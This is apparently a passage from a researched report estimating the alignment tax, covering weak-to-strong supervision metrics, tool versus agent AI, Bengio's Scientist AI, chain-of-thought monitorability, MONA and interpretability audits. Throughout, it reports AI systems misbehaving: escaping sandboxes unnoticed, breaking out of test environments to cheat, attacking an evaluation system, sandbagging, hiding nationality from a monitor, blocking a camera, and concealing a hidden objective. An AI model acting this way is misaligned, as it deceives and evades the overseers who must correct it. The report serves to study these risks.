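The full report identifies the method tested in this trial as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78, so the trial gives no direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless describes the result as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's own summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective. The trial has no reported PGR, so we can't convert its result into a tax.

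Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the large model's knowledge. They asked it to choose between two replies with a single letter, and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Letting it reason first might have worked better. This explanation is plausible, and one trial of one method is weak evidence. But the agents had found their methods by exploiting features of two small models and particular datasets, and the researchers say that such features may be missing elsewhere. Until someone repeats the result on a frontier model, 0.97 is evidence only of what is possible in a favourable case and shouldn't be used in a forecast.

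*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, addressed several weaknesses in the scoring. The researchers had agents reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark for each fault was kept entirely hidden from them. The top method improved the hidden score for all ten faults, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. An automatic check rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's score on one of three ability tests. These results are better evidence of transfer than the Sonnet trial, but the experiment had no weak supervisor. Existing benchmarks defined good behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when nobody can define it.

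The research in the first study was cheap at $18,000, which affects how often a developer can afford to repeat it. PGR is supposed to measure the loss of performance in the finished model, which is separate from the cost of the research.

### Is PGR a good measure of the tax?

The ceiling is an imperfect stand-in for the unaligned baseline. If nobody can reliably tell a good research plan from a bad one, a company that is careless about alignment has no more access to correct labels than a careful one. Both train on flawed judgments and lose about the same amount of ability, so the alignment tax could be zero even with a PGR of 0.2. A tax appears when the careless company can use a signal that the careful one won't rely on alone. It might train a trading system purely on profit, while its competitor also requires people to understand and approve the trades. PGR doesn't measure the difference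 in ability between the two companies' systems, and it may greatly overstate the tax for work that nobody can judge.

The weak supervisor is usually trained on a small set of correct labels, and a developer could instead train the strong model directly on that set. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a second ratio to compare the two approaches. When it is below 1, direct training gives better results with less computing, which can happen even when PGR is high.

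PGR can also include ability that the student had before training. In one of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' experiments, the weak model scored 52.6% and the ceiling was 87.0%. The student scored 79.4% before any training on the task, which would already be a PGR of 0.78. They avoided this by measuring improvement from the student's untrained score. On their scale, plain training on weak labels recovered 87% of the possible improvement, whereas the standard formula would give 97%.

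When the weak score and the ceiling are nearly equal, PGR becomes meaningless. If they are 70.0% and 70.1%, a student that scores 71.0% has a PGR of 10, or 1,000%. Le and colleagues report values of 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%, so it is safer to look at the weak, student and ceiling scores themselves.

More basically, researchers can calculate PGR only if they know the right answers, in which case they don't need a weak supervisor. Researchers also used correct answers to develop many of these methods. Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their student models against correct answers while refining their techniques, although they kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of this process. On those tasks, using correct answers rather than weak labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 0.1. Wen and colleagues' agents received a score based on correct answers after every attempt.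 Someone supervising a superhuman model on a fuzzy task wouldn't have correct answers, so the same methods could do worse in practice than in the experiments.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), notes that agents can raise a score such as PGR, but people still have to judge whether the result applies to a real superhuman system, and there is no answer key for that judgment. If developers train agents to make it by rewarding conclusions that people find convincing, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

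Small models may also make different kinds of mistakes from human supervisors. A large language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can predict what people will say, including their mistakes. It has had much less training in predicting the errors of a small model. Burns and colleagues warned that this could make their results too optimistic, because a superhuman AI might easily give the answer its human supervisor expects. They found some support for this worry in their own data, where larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, as if those errors were hard to learn. They suggested checking the results with real people, for instance by having eight-year-olds supervise a strong model.

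In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a similar danger for methods that look for truth inside a model without correct labels. They gave a model pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Accuracy fell because the methods tended to pick up whatever was most prominent in the model, which was sometimes the character's opinion. No method they tried was reliable across their tests. One of the methods, contrast-consistent search, is also the first step in the agents' method that scored 0.93.

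Pretraining may make the problem look easier in another way. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined hundreds of versions of language models saved at different points during pretraining. Early versions failed to outperform their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later on. The theory in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise assumes that the strong model already represents the task before the weak one trains it. Human writing contains plenty of film reviews and school mathematics but no examples of superhuman work. A model would have to learn superhuman skills by other means, and weak labels might not bring them out as easily.

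There is some evidence against the worry that a weaker supervisor will hold a stronger model to its own level. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a newer model that had already learned from unlabelled pictures. The newer model became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. Weak supervision can therefore draw out an ability that the training data never demonstrated, at least for recognising everyday objects.

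Even a PGR of 1 on superhuman tasks would be weak evidence about a model's goals, because a model waiting for a chance to do harm could earn the same score as an aligned one. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raises the possibility that a strong model will behave well in areas its weak supervisor understands and deceive the supervisor in areas it doesn't understand.

Weak supervision can help with sandbagging, a form of deception in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, researchers trained models to sandbag on mathematics, science and coding problems, then reliably restored their performance by combining imitation and reinforcement learning under a weak supervisor. The method worked only if the models couldn't distinguish training from real use. It also didn't show whether the models would use their recovered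 ability safely, so a developer would need a separate check on the model's goals, which would add to whatever tax the PGR implies.

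## Must aligned systems give up the most efficient designs?

Debate and weak-to-strong training leave developers free to build the most capable model they can and then try to supervise it. Some researchers doubt that supervision will be enough for superhuman AI. They would restrict the design itself, for example by stopping the AI from acting on its own or from reasoning in ways people can't read. A short argument suggests that any such restriction carries an alignment tax:

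1. Developers find the most capable designs by searching among everything they could build.
2. A safety rule removes some of those designs from the search.
3. The best permitted design is therefore at most as good as the best design overall, and usually worse.

Let *D* be the set of all designs, *S* the permitted ones and *V*(*d*) the value of design *d*. Every design in *S* is also in *D*, so the largest *V* in *S* can't exceed the largest *V* in *D*. The two maximums are equal only if *S* includes one of the best designs in *D*.

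This gives the sign of the tax but not its size. Suppose a developer has 1,000 possible designs, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a safety rule removes 900 of them at random. The best of 1,000 scores 99.9 on average and the best of 100 scores 99.0, so the rule lowers the best score by less than a point. Now suppose instead that a few designs are far better than the rest, with a design ten times as good being ten times as rare. The best of 100 will then typically be about a tenth as good as the best of 1,000. The loss could be even larger if the feature that makes a design powerful also makes it dangerous, because the rule would then remove the top designs first.

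In practice, the alignment tax might even be negative. Developers try only a tiny fraction of possible designs, and a rule might steer them towards better ones. They also search for designs that score well on some measure, which may not match what they want. A rule can't raise the best possible score, but it can exclude designs that reach a high score by cheating.

### Are aligned systems more complex?

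Wei Dai made a related argument in an exchange with Christiano. He expected aligned AIs to be more complex than unaligned ones, which would make them more expensive to design, code, maintain and secure. An unaligned AI can have a simple goal, such as making paperclips, but an aligned one needs a human controller or some process for working out what people value, and an attacker can try to deceive either. Its developers must also keep it aligned as they improve it.

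Dai thought efficient aligned AIs could almost certainly exist. But he expected them to take much more time and money to build, for many messy reasons, as Yudkowsky did in his list of delays. His objection therefore doesn't depend on safety rules excluding the best design.

Christiano, who wants alignment's share of the cost to shrink as systems grow, replied that he was looking for a recipe that would turn the products of a line of AI research into an aligned system. He expected some lines of research to have no such recipe, and thought that proving this would help persuade people to treat them with care. Dai objected that separate recipes for two techniques might not work for a system that combines the techniques, while a careless developer could combine them freely. Christiano hoped to deal with the important combinations one at a time, but said this had little chance of success without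 new concepts.

Language models weaken Dai's point about complexity. A model trained to predict human writing learns a lot about what people value, whether or not its developer cares about alignment. Aligned and unaligned systems both contain that knowledge, so the extra complexity of an aligned system lies in making it act on that knowledge reliably. Dai's points about security and repeated upgrades still apply.

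### Systems that advise but do not act

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but lets the driver decide whether to take it. A "tool AI" would answer much harder questions in the same way, and people would carry out its suggestions.

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies the constrained-search argument to this proposal. An agent, meaning an AI that acts on its own, can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to only answer questions. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and that someone could accept the argument and still think the two are equally intelligent.

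Gwern also argues that waiting for human approval widens the gap by limiting speed. If a person's approval accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system, improving the AI can never make the system more than twice as fast. Approval also adds proportionally more time as models get faster. If an engineer takes ten minutes to review work that takes an AI 90 minutes, the review adds 11% to the time. It adds 111% if a newer AI does the same work in nine minutes, and 1,000% if the AI takes one minute.

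Human approval can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick.

Gwern also argues that acting helps an AI learn, because it can choose which data to collect. An experiment that concentrates its measurements where the uncertainty is greatest can be at least 50% more efficient than one that spreads them evenly. This advantage is easy to overstate for current systems, because language models get much of their knowledge from predicting a fixed collection of text, which doesn't require them to act.

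It may also be hard to keep a tool from becoming an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal. The best plan will use the most effective resources available, including the AI itself, so the tool may well recommend that its owner let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training an AI to solve hard problems tends to make it behave like an agent. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

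### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the most developed attempt to build a powerful AI that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and estimates probabilities. Its intended uses are helping human scientists, blocking dangerous actions by other AIs, and helping researchers build superintelligence more safely.

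*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes the design in more detail. If a company's website says that its drug cures migraines, an ordinary language model learns to write similar sentences. The Scientist AI would instead record that the company made this claim on a certain date, and treat the drug's effect as an unknown to estimate from all the evidence. Its training would never reward it for what happens after someone uses its predictions, so it would have no incentive to make predictions that manipulate people.

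When the system needs to act, it queries the predictor through separate code that people can inspect. Before an answer is given, a guardrail checks whether giving it would raise the logarithm of the predicted odds of harm by more than a threshold, *α*, compared with giving no answer. If so, the guardrail withholds the answer. For example, if *α* is the natural logarithm of 2, it withholds any answer predicted to more than double the odds of harm.

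Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build this design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim is about the predictor's accuracy, but the unaligned baseline here is an agent. A perfectly honest predictor of share prices could still earn less than an agent that trades on its own predictions within milliseconds.

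Nobody can measure that gap yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it, and LawZero has so far only proposed experiments to test the theory's assumptions. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

The first product will be a guardrail for other companies' models, and The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* also describes the immediate goal as a tool to attach to existing systems. Adding a guardrail is much less restrictive than replacing agents altogether. The tax would be the cost of running the predictor on each proposed action, plus the value of any useful actions it wrongly blocked. But if agents improve faster than the predictor, there will be more actions it can't assess,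 and it will have to either block them or let them through.

### What a formal guarantee would cover

Bengio and colleagues also prove a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective, then ask what share of each group would cause serious harm even behind the guardrail. They argue that this share is tiny because, to cause such harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many answers.

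To see why coordination matters, suppose a disaster requires the predictor to understate the risk in 20 separate answers, and chance errors do this in one answer out of ten. If the errors are independent, the probability of all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰. This calculation fails if a single fault affects all 20 answers, so the theorem also needs assumptions about training. One is that nothing in training rewards predictors for their effects on the world. Without such a reward, training does not directly favour dangerous predictors.

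The guarantee is narrow even if the assumptions hold. It covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the data don't reveal. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a reader's critique, questions whether the training method would work and predicts that a successful Scientist AI would suffer the same alignment failures as agents.

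The theorem's conditions create the tax, because a developer who wants this guarantee can't train the predictor on rewards such as profit or user approval, while competitors can. Nobody has built the system, so we don't know how much less capable this restriction would make it, or whether that gap has grown or shrunk as other models have improved.

### Reasoning that people can read

A milder restriction lets an AI act but requires it to reason in words that people, or other AIs, can check. This excludes designs that do most of their thinking in internal states. Such designs could be more efficient, because a model's internal state holds thousands of numbers at every step and a written word conveys much less information.

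Looped language models, for example, already move in this direction by passing their internal state through the same layers several times before writing each word. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of loops in two such models on eight tasks. On most tasks, the models wrote about the same amount of reasoning when they used more loops. A developer therefore can't tell from the length of the text how much of the thinking happened inside the model.

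*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their design decisions might affect it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) then measured what developers give up to preserve it. The paper defined monitorability as how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. In almost every test, monitors did much better when they read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers.

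OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, and compared them at different lengths of reasoning. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI used the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computing and the small loss of ability that come with switching to the smaller model. It didn't express the tax as a single percentage.

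Suppose the small model costs a tenth as much per word but must write 15 times as many words to do equally well. It then costs 50% more to run. Its answers might also take longer to arrive, and OpenAI didn't count this delay in its comparison. OpenAI trained each model only once and measured ability only in mathematics, science and coding, so the trade-off could differ in other training runs or subjects.

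The switch also works only when a smaller model can match the larger one. A developer that wants the best possible result will run its largest model at full effort, and no smaller model can replace it. OpenAI's results are therefore weak evidence about the size of the tax at the limit of what AI can do.

Tests of new models during 2026 support Pachocki's warning that readable reasoning is becoming less reliable. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra, which reports that the model's written reasoning contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. In September, *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) cited a report in The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking.

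The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar trend in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra did not need to write any working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was on problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

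This suggests that the tax for requiring readable reasoning has risen. When models could do little reasoning internally, a developer lost almost nothing by making them write it all down. A model that can do internally what would take a student 40 minutes could answer much faster and more cheaply without the text. But nobody has repeated OpenAI's measurement on the newest models, so we don't know how much the tax has risen.

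Watching only an AI's actions is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments for running programs safely) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Even with its safeguards turned off, this version refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

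### Training without long-range rewards

An AI can also learn harmful plans from the rewards it gets in training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards an action for everything that follows from it. If *r*ᵢ is the reward at step *i*, an ordinary agent learns to maximise

*r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

where *γ* determines how much later rewards count. The agent can therefore learn a long plan for deceiving whoever awards the rewards.

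*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets *γ* to zero. The agent then learns only from the immediate reward plus an approval score. An overseer bases this score on how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that look sensible to the overseer.

Researchers tested MONA in three artificial settings. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored well with poor programs. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward, but its programs did better on separate tests that neither model had seen. The alignment tax was negative in this setting because ordinary training had optimised the wrong measure.

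MONA did reduce accuracy in the second setting. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor almost never detected this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality. Its accuracy was therefore up to about 30 percentage points lower, but only because the developer had forbidden the use of nationality.

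The third was a simple game in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected two rewards. MONA agents pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent sometimes needed to plan further ahead to finish the task. They could still find a planning distance long enough for the task but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

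Approval can take a lot of work because MONA, like process supervision, needs a judgment for every step, although a trained model can supply these. As a shortcut, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the AI finish the loan application task and used its result as the approval score. The model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

MONA's main drawback is that it loses good ideas that people can't recognise in advance. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of Move 37, which experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They propose the method for AI well beyond human ability and don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they considered limited.

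That is also where the tax would probably be highest. An overseer who is nearly as good as the AI will approve most of its best ideas. As the AI's lead over the overseer grows, more of its best ideas will look like mistakes, and the developer must either forgo them or pay for better judgment. Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets and whole research projects as ways to produce approval scores. The rise in the tax is still a prediction, because the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and a toy game.

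### Would the restrictions matter in practice?

One reply to the constrained-search argument is that most work doesn't need the forbidden designs. An AI that translates contracts gains little from secret reasoning or from plans that surprise its owner. But a small average loss in performance across tasks can still mean a large loss of profit. Suppose a restriction doesn't affect performance on 95% of a company's tasks and halves it on the other 5%. The average loss is 2.5%. If those 5% of tasks earn 60% of the company's profit, and profit falls in proportion to performance, the company loses 30% of its profit.

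A limited system might also be enough for the work that matters most. Yudkowsky preferred that the first very advanced AI be limited to particular tasks, rather than try to carry out everything humanity values. Bengio hopes that Scientist AI will help people build superintelligence safely, and Leike thinks people need only an AI they can trust to do alignment research. Such a system doesn't have to match an unrestricted agent at everything, but it has to finish its job before someone else's unrestricted agent causes a disaster, and finishing in time may require a lot of ability. Agreed limits on everyone's AI would give the limited system more time.

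The third reply is that unrestricted designs may fail at their owners' expense. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Similarly, when AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking test, the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's evaluation system, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but a company whose agents behaved this way would have to spend time investigating them and might lose customers.

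These costs encourage developers to accept some restrictions, but only when developers bear the costs themselves and can trace them to the design. In DeepMind's loan experiment, the hidden discrimination made the model's decisions more accurate by the lender's measure. A real lender could profit from such a system for years while harming the applicants it rejected, and would have little financial reason to switch to the restricted design until a regulator or court discovered the discrimination.

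## What does it cost to inspect the inside of a frontier model?

A developer can build the model it wants, without restricting its designs, and then run an interpretability audit. In such an audit, researchers examine the model's internal computation for goals or knowledge that its behaviour doesn't reveal.

Such audits may matter more as models get better at hiding their motives. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger says that judging a model's behaviour will probably get harder, but that there is no fundamental reason why examining its thinking must. A more capable model is better at acting aligned during a test, but it is not clearly better at doing so without thinking about the test.

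The developer has to pay to build tools for the model, run them on its internal activity, and have people or other AI systems work out what the results mean.

### Sparse autoencoders

The numbers that represent a text inside a language model are called activations, and each layer produces its own list. One number rarely has one meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that separates the ideas mixed together in each list. It rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on idioms such as "hit the nail on the head". If *x* is the list of activations, *x̂* the SAE's reconstruction and *k* the number of active features, training minimises

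‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λk*,

where *λ* is the penalty for each active feature.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. Training them took over 20% as much compute as GPT-3. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, roughly the size of a million copies of English Wikipedia. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) puts the compute used at about 15% of that used to train the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. That percentage is within the 5 to 20% of development cost that Leike guessed for all the alignment work on InstructGPT.

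An audit of one model might need much less than Google DeepMind's project, which covered every layer of two models and released over 2,000 versions of its SAEs so that outside researchers could study many different questions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports training five transcoders on all layers of a four-billion-parameter model in about 140 chip-hours. A transcoder is similar to an SAE and imitates one step of the model's computation.

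*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of these dictionaries. Suppose a model has *N* parameters and a developer trains a dictionary with *P* parameters on *D* tokens. Running the model to collect activations takes 2*ND* operations, and training the dictionary takes 6*PD*. Training the model itself on *T* tokens takes about 6*NT*. Dividing one by the other gives the dictionary's share of the training cost:

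share = (*D*/*T*) × (1/3 + *P*/*N*).

How this share changes with model size depends on how many features a larger model needs. For a standard design, *P*/*N* is roughly the number of features per layer divided by six times the layer's width (the length of its list of activations). If the number of features per layer grows in proportion to the width, the share stays the same. If it grows in proportion to the total number of parameters, doubling both the width and the number of layers roughly quadruples the share. Nobody knows how many features a superhuman model would need.

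For its next, larger release, Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters to cover the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in *Gemma Scope 2* that researchers still don't agree on how to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A developer can therefore spend more on an SAE without knowing how much it improves the audit.

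### Circuit tracing

An SAE shows which ideas are present, but not how the model combines them. Circuit tracing replaces part of the model with features and maps how each feature influences the others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

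Most of the cost is labour. Anthropic says it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt, even one of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If each attempt takes three hours, successful or not, a useful explanation takes an average of about 12 hours. If a 50-word prompt took three hours and the work grew in proportion to length, a reasoning model's 5,000-word chain of thought would take 300 hours.

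The tools can also be expensive to build. The most detailed version, a cross-layer transcoder, lets each feature affect every later layer, so its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues skip calculations for inactive features, so computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but they still have to store all the parameters. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for their two smallest models, with 270 million and one billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training one for another one-billion-parameter model in 17 hours on eight chips, or 136 chip-hours.

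### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one thing in a model's activations, such as a sign that the model is lying. To build a probe for lying, researchers collect activations from labelled examples of lies and true statements, then find a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two.

Probes take almost no compute to run. For a model with 7.6 billion parameters and 3,584 activations per layer, a probe on one layer adds about one operation for every two million the model already performs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) suggests that probes or SAEs might use little enough compute to monitor every token during a production training run.

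The harder part is getting labeled examples. A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for, and training it requires examples whose answers they already know. They can tell a model to lie and record what happens inside it, but a superhuman model that lies for its own reasons might look different inside. They can't label examples of that until they have caught such a model by some other means.

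### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool that doesn't need these labels. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One reads an activation list and writes a description of it, and the other tries to reconstruct the list from the description alone. Researchers train the pair to reconstruct the list accurately, which favors descriptions that contain useful information.

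For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with the word "rabbit", and the description mentioned a rabbit before the line began. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, made related changes such as "carrots" to "cheese", and fed the result back into the model. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended. Such descriptions can therefore identify something that affects what the model does next.

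Building an NLA takes fairly little compute, but running one on many tokens takes a lot. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the main stage of training the NLA took a day and a half on 16 chips, or 576 chip-hours. The NLA then writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so using it to read everything a model writes would be a tax of about 50,000% by Leike's measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

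Auditors therefore take samples, which can miss things. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the researchers read 50 random tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. Signs that Claude suspected a test appeared less often in the NLA's output than in what Claude openly said.

The descriptions can also be wrong. In the rabbit example, one included a quotation about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. They check important findings by other methods, which adds work. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description matches what the model is sensitive to.

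More training doesn't reliably improve natural language autoencoders (NLAs). In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims and made NLAs work better on long transcripts. Results on all their evaluations improved early in training, but extended training could worsen performance on some auditing tasks.

An activation oracle, which answers questions about a model's activations, is a cheaper alternative. It needs only one lightly modified copy of the model, compared with two for an NLA (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested one on a model trained to hint at the word "tree" without ever saying it, and the oracle revealed both the word and the model's goal.

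But the wording of a question can suggest an answer to the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. Its answer could then be correct but reveal only what the auditor could have read in the transcript.

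Developers can reuse some of these tools. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training a new natural language autoencoder (NLA) for every fine-tuned copy of a model would cost more than the audit. The paper applied one NLA unchanged to three copies that each concealed a different word. On identical text, the NLA's descriptions differed between copies, so it was detecting something inside them.

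### Finding a hidden objective

Anthropic has tested whole audits on a version of Claude with a hidden objective. Researchers trained it on a fictional study of 52 biases in RLHF reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases and conceal this. An auditor succeeds by discovering that the model's odd behaviours share the aim of exploiting reward model biases.

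In 2025, three of four human teams found the objective. The fourth could talk to the model but couldn't examine its internals or training data. In May 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents questioned the model, used the inspection tools, and wrote a report. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that agents with an NLA but no training data succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs. Without the NLA they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

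SAEs had helped in earlier experiments, but only when researchers trained them on data that included the fictional study. In the 2026 exercise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the SAEs on general data, and they revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the motive that connected them. Anthropic can't count on having the right training data in a real audit, because it wouldn't know in advance which documents had caused the problem.

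The results also depended on the layer. The output of an NLA trained just before the middle of the model mentioned the model's exploitation of reward models. The output of another, trained two-thirds of the way through, mentioned specific biases but not the general motive. An auditor who didn't know which layer to examine might have to build tools for many of them.

Agents are cheap enough to run repeatedly. If each run has a 15% chance of success and the runs are independent, 19 of them give a 95% chance that at least one finds the motive. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study cost $22 an hour, so 19 ten-hour runs would cost about $4,200. But the developer would have 19 reports, most of them wrong, and someone would have to find the right one. The runs might also make the same mistake. Agents that could search all the model's training data did worse than those that could search only the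 pretraining text, because they tended to assume the problem had started in later training.

### Audits before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user was a native speaker of that language, which led researchers to faulty training data. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection.

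The audits also found that Claude suspects tests more often than it says. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, NLA descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned being suspicious. This supports Hubinger's argument that inspection can reveal what behaviour doesn't show. But the researchers can't observe Claude's beliefs, so they can't check whether 16% is accurate.

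AI agents already do much of the work in these audits. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes how one agent sets up a situation and tries to make the model misbehave, while another model judges the result. He calls this very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available. By January 2026, Claude was also doing most of the transcript reading.

In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If the smaller team with these tools does at least as much as the full team without them, the tools raise output per person by at least 11 to 33%. The managers were thinking of all their work, including programming, so the gain in auditing alone could be larger or smaller. Models have also improved since then.

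Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes auditing a model several times during training, using perhaps half a dozen independent methods because no single one is reliable. If an audit finds a problem, the developer looks for the cause and retrains the model from an earlier version. The retraining could cost far more than the audits. For example, if each audit costs 2% of the original training budget and each retraining costs 10%, a model that fails three audits and passes the fourth would add 38% to the budget, with 8% for audits and 30% for retraining.

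Using fewer methods is also risky, because each round favours models that pass the tests, whether or not they are aligned. The essay suggests that a developer with a full set of excellent tests might repeat the process thousands of times without making the tests much less reliable, while one with only two or three could be misled after a few rounds.

### An estimate for a frontier model

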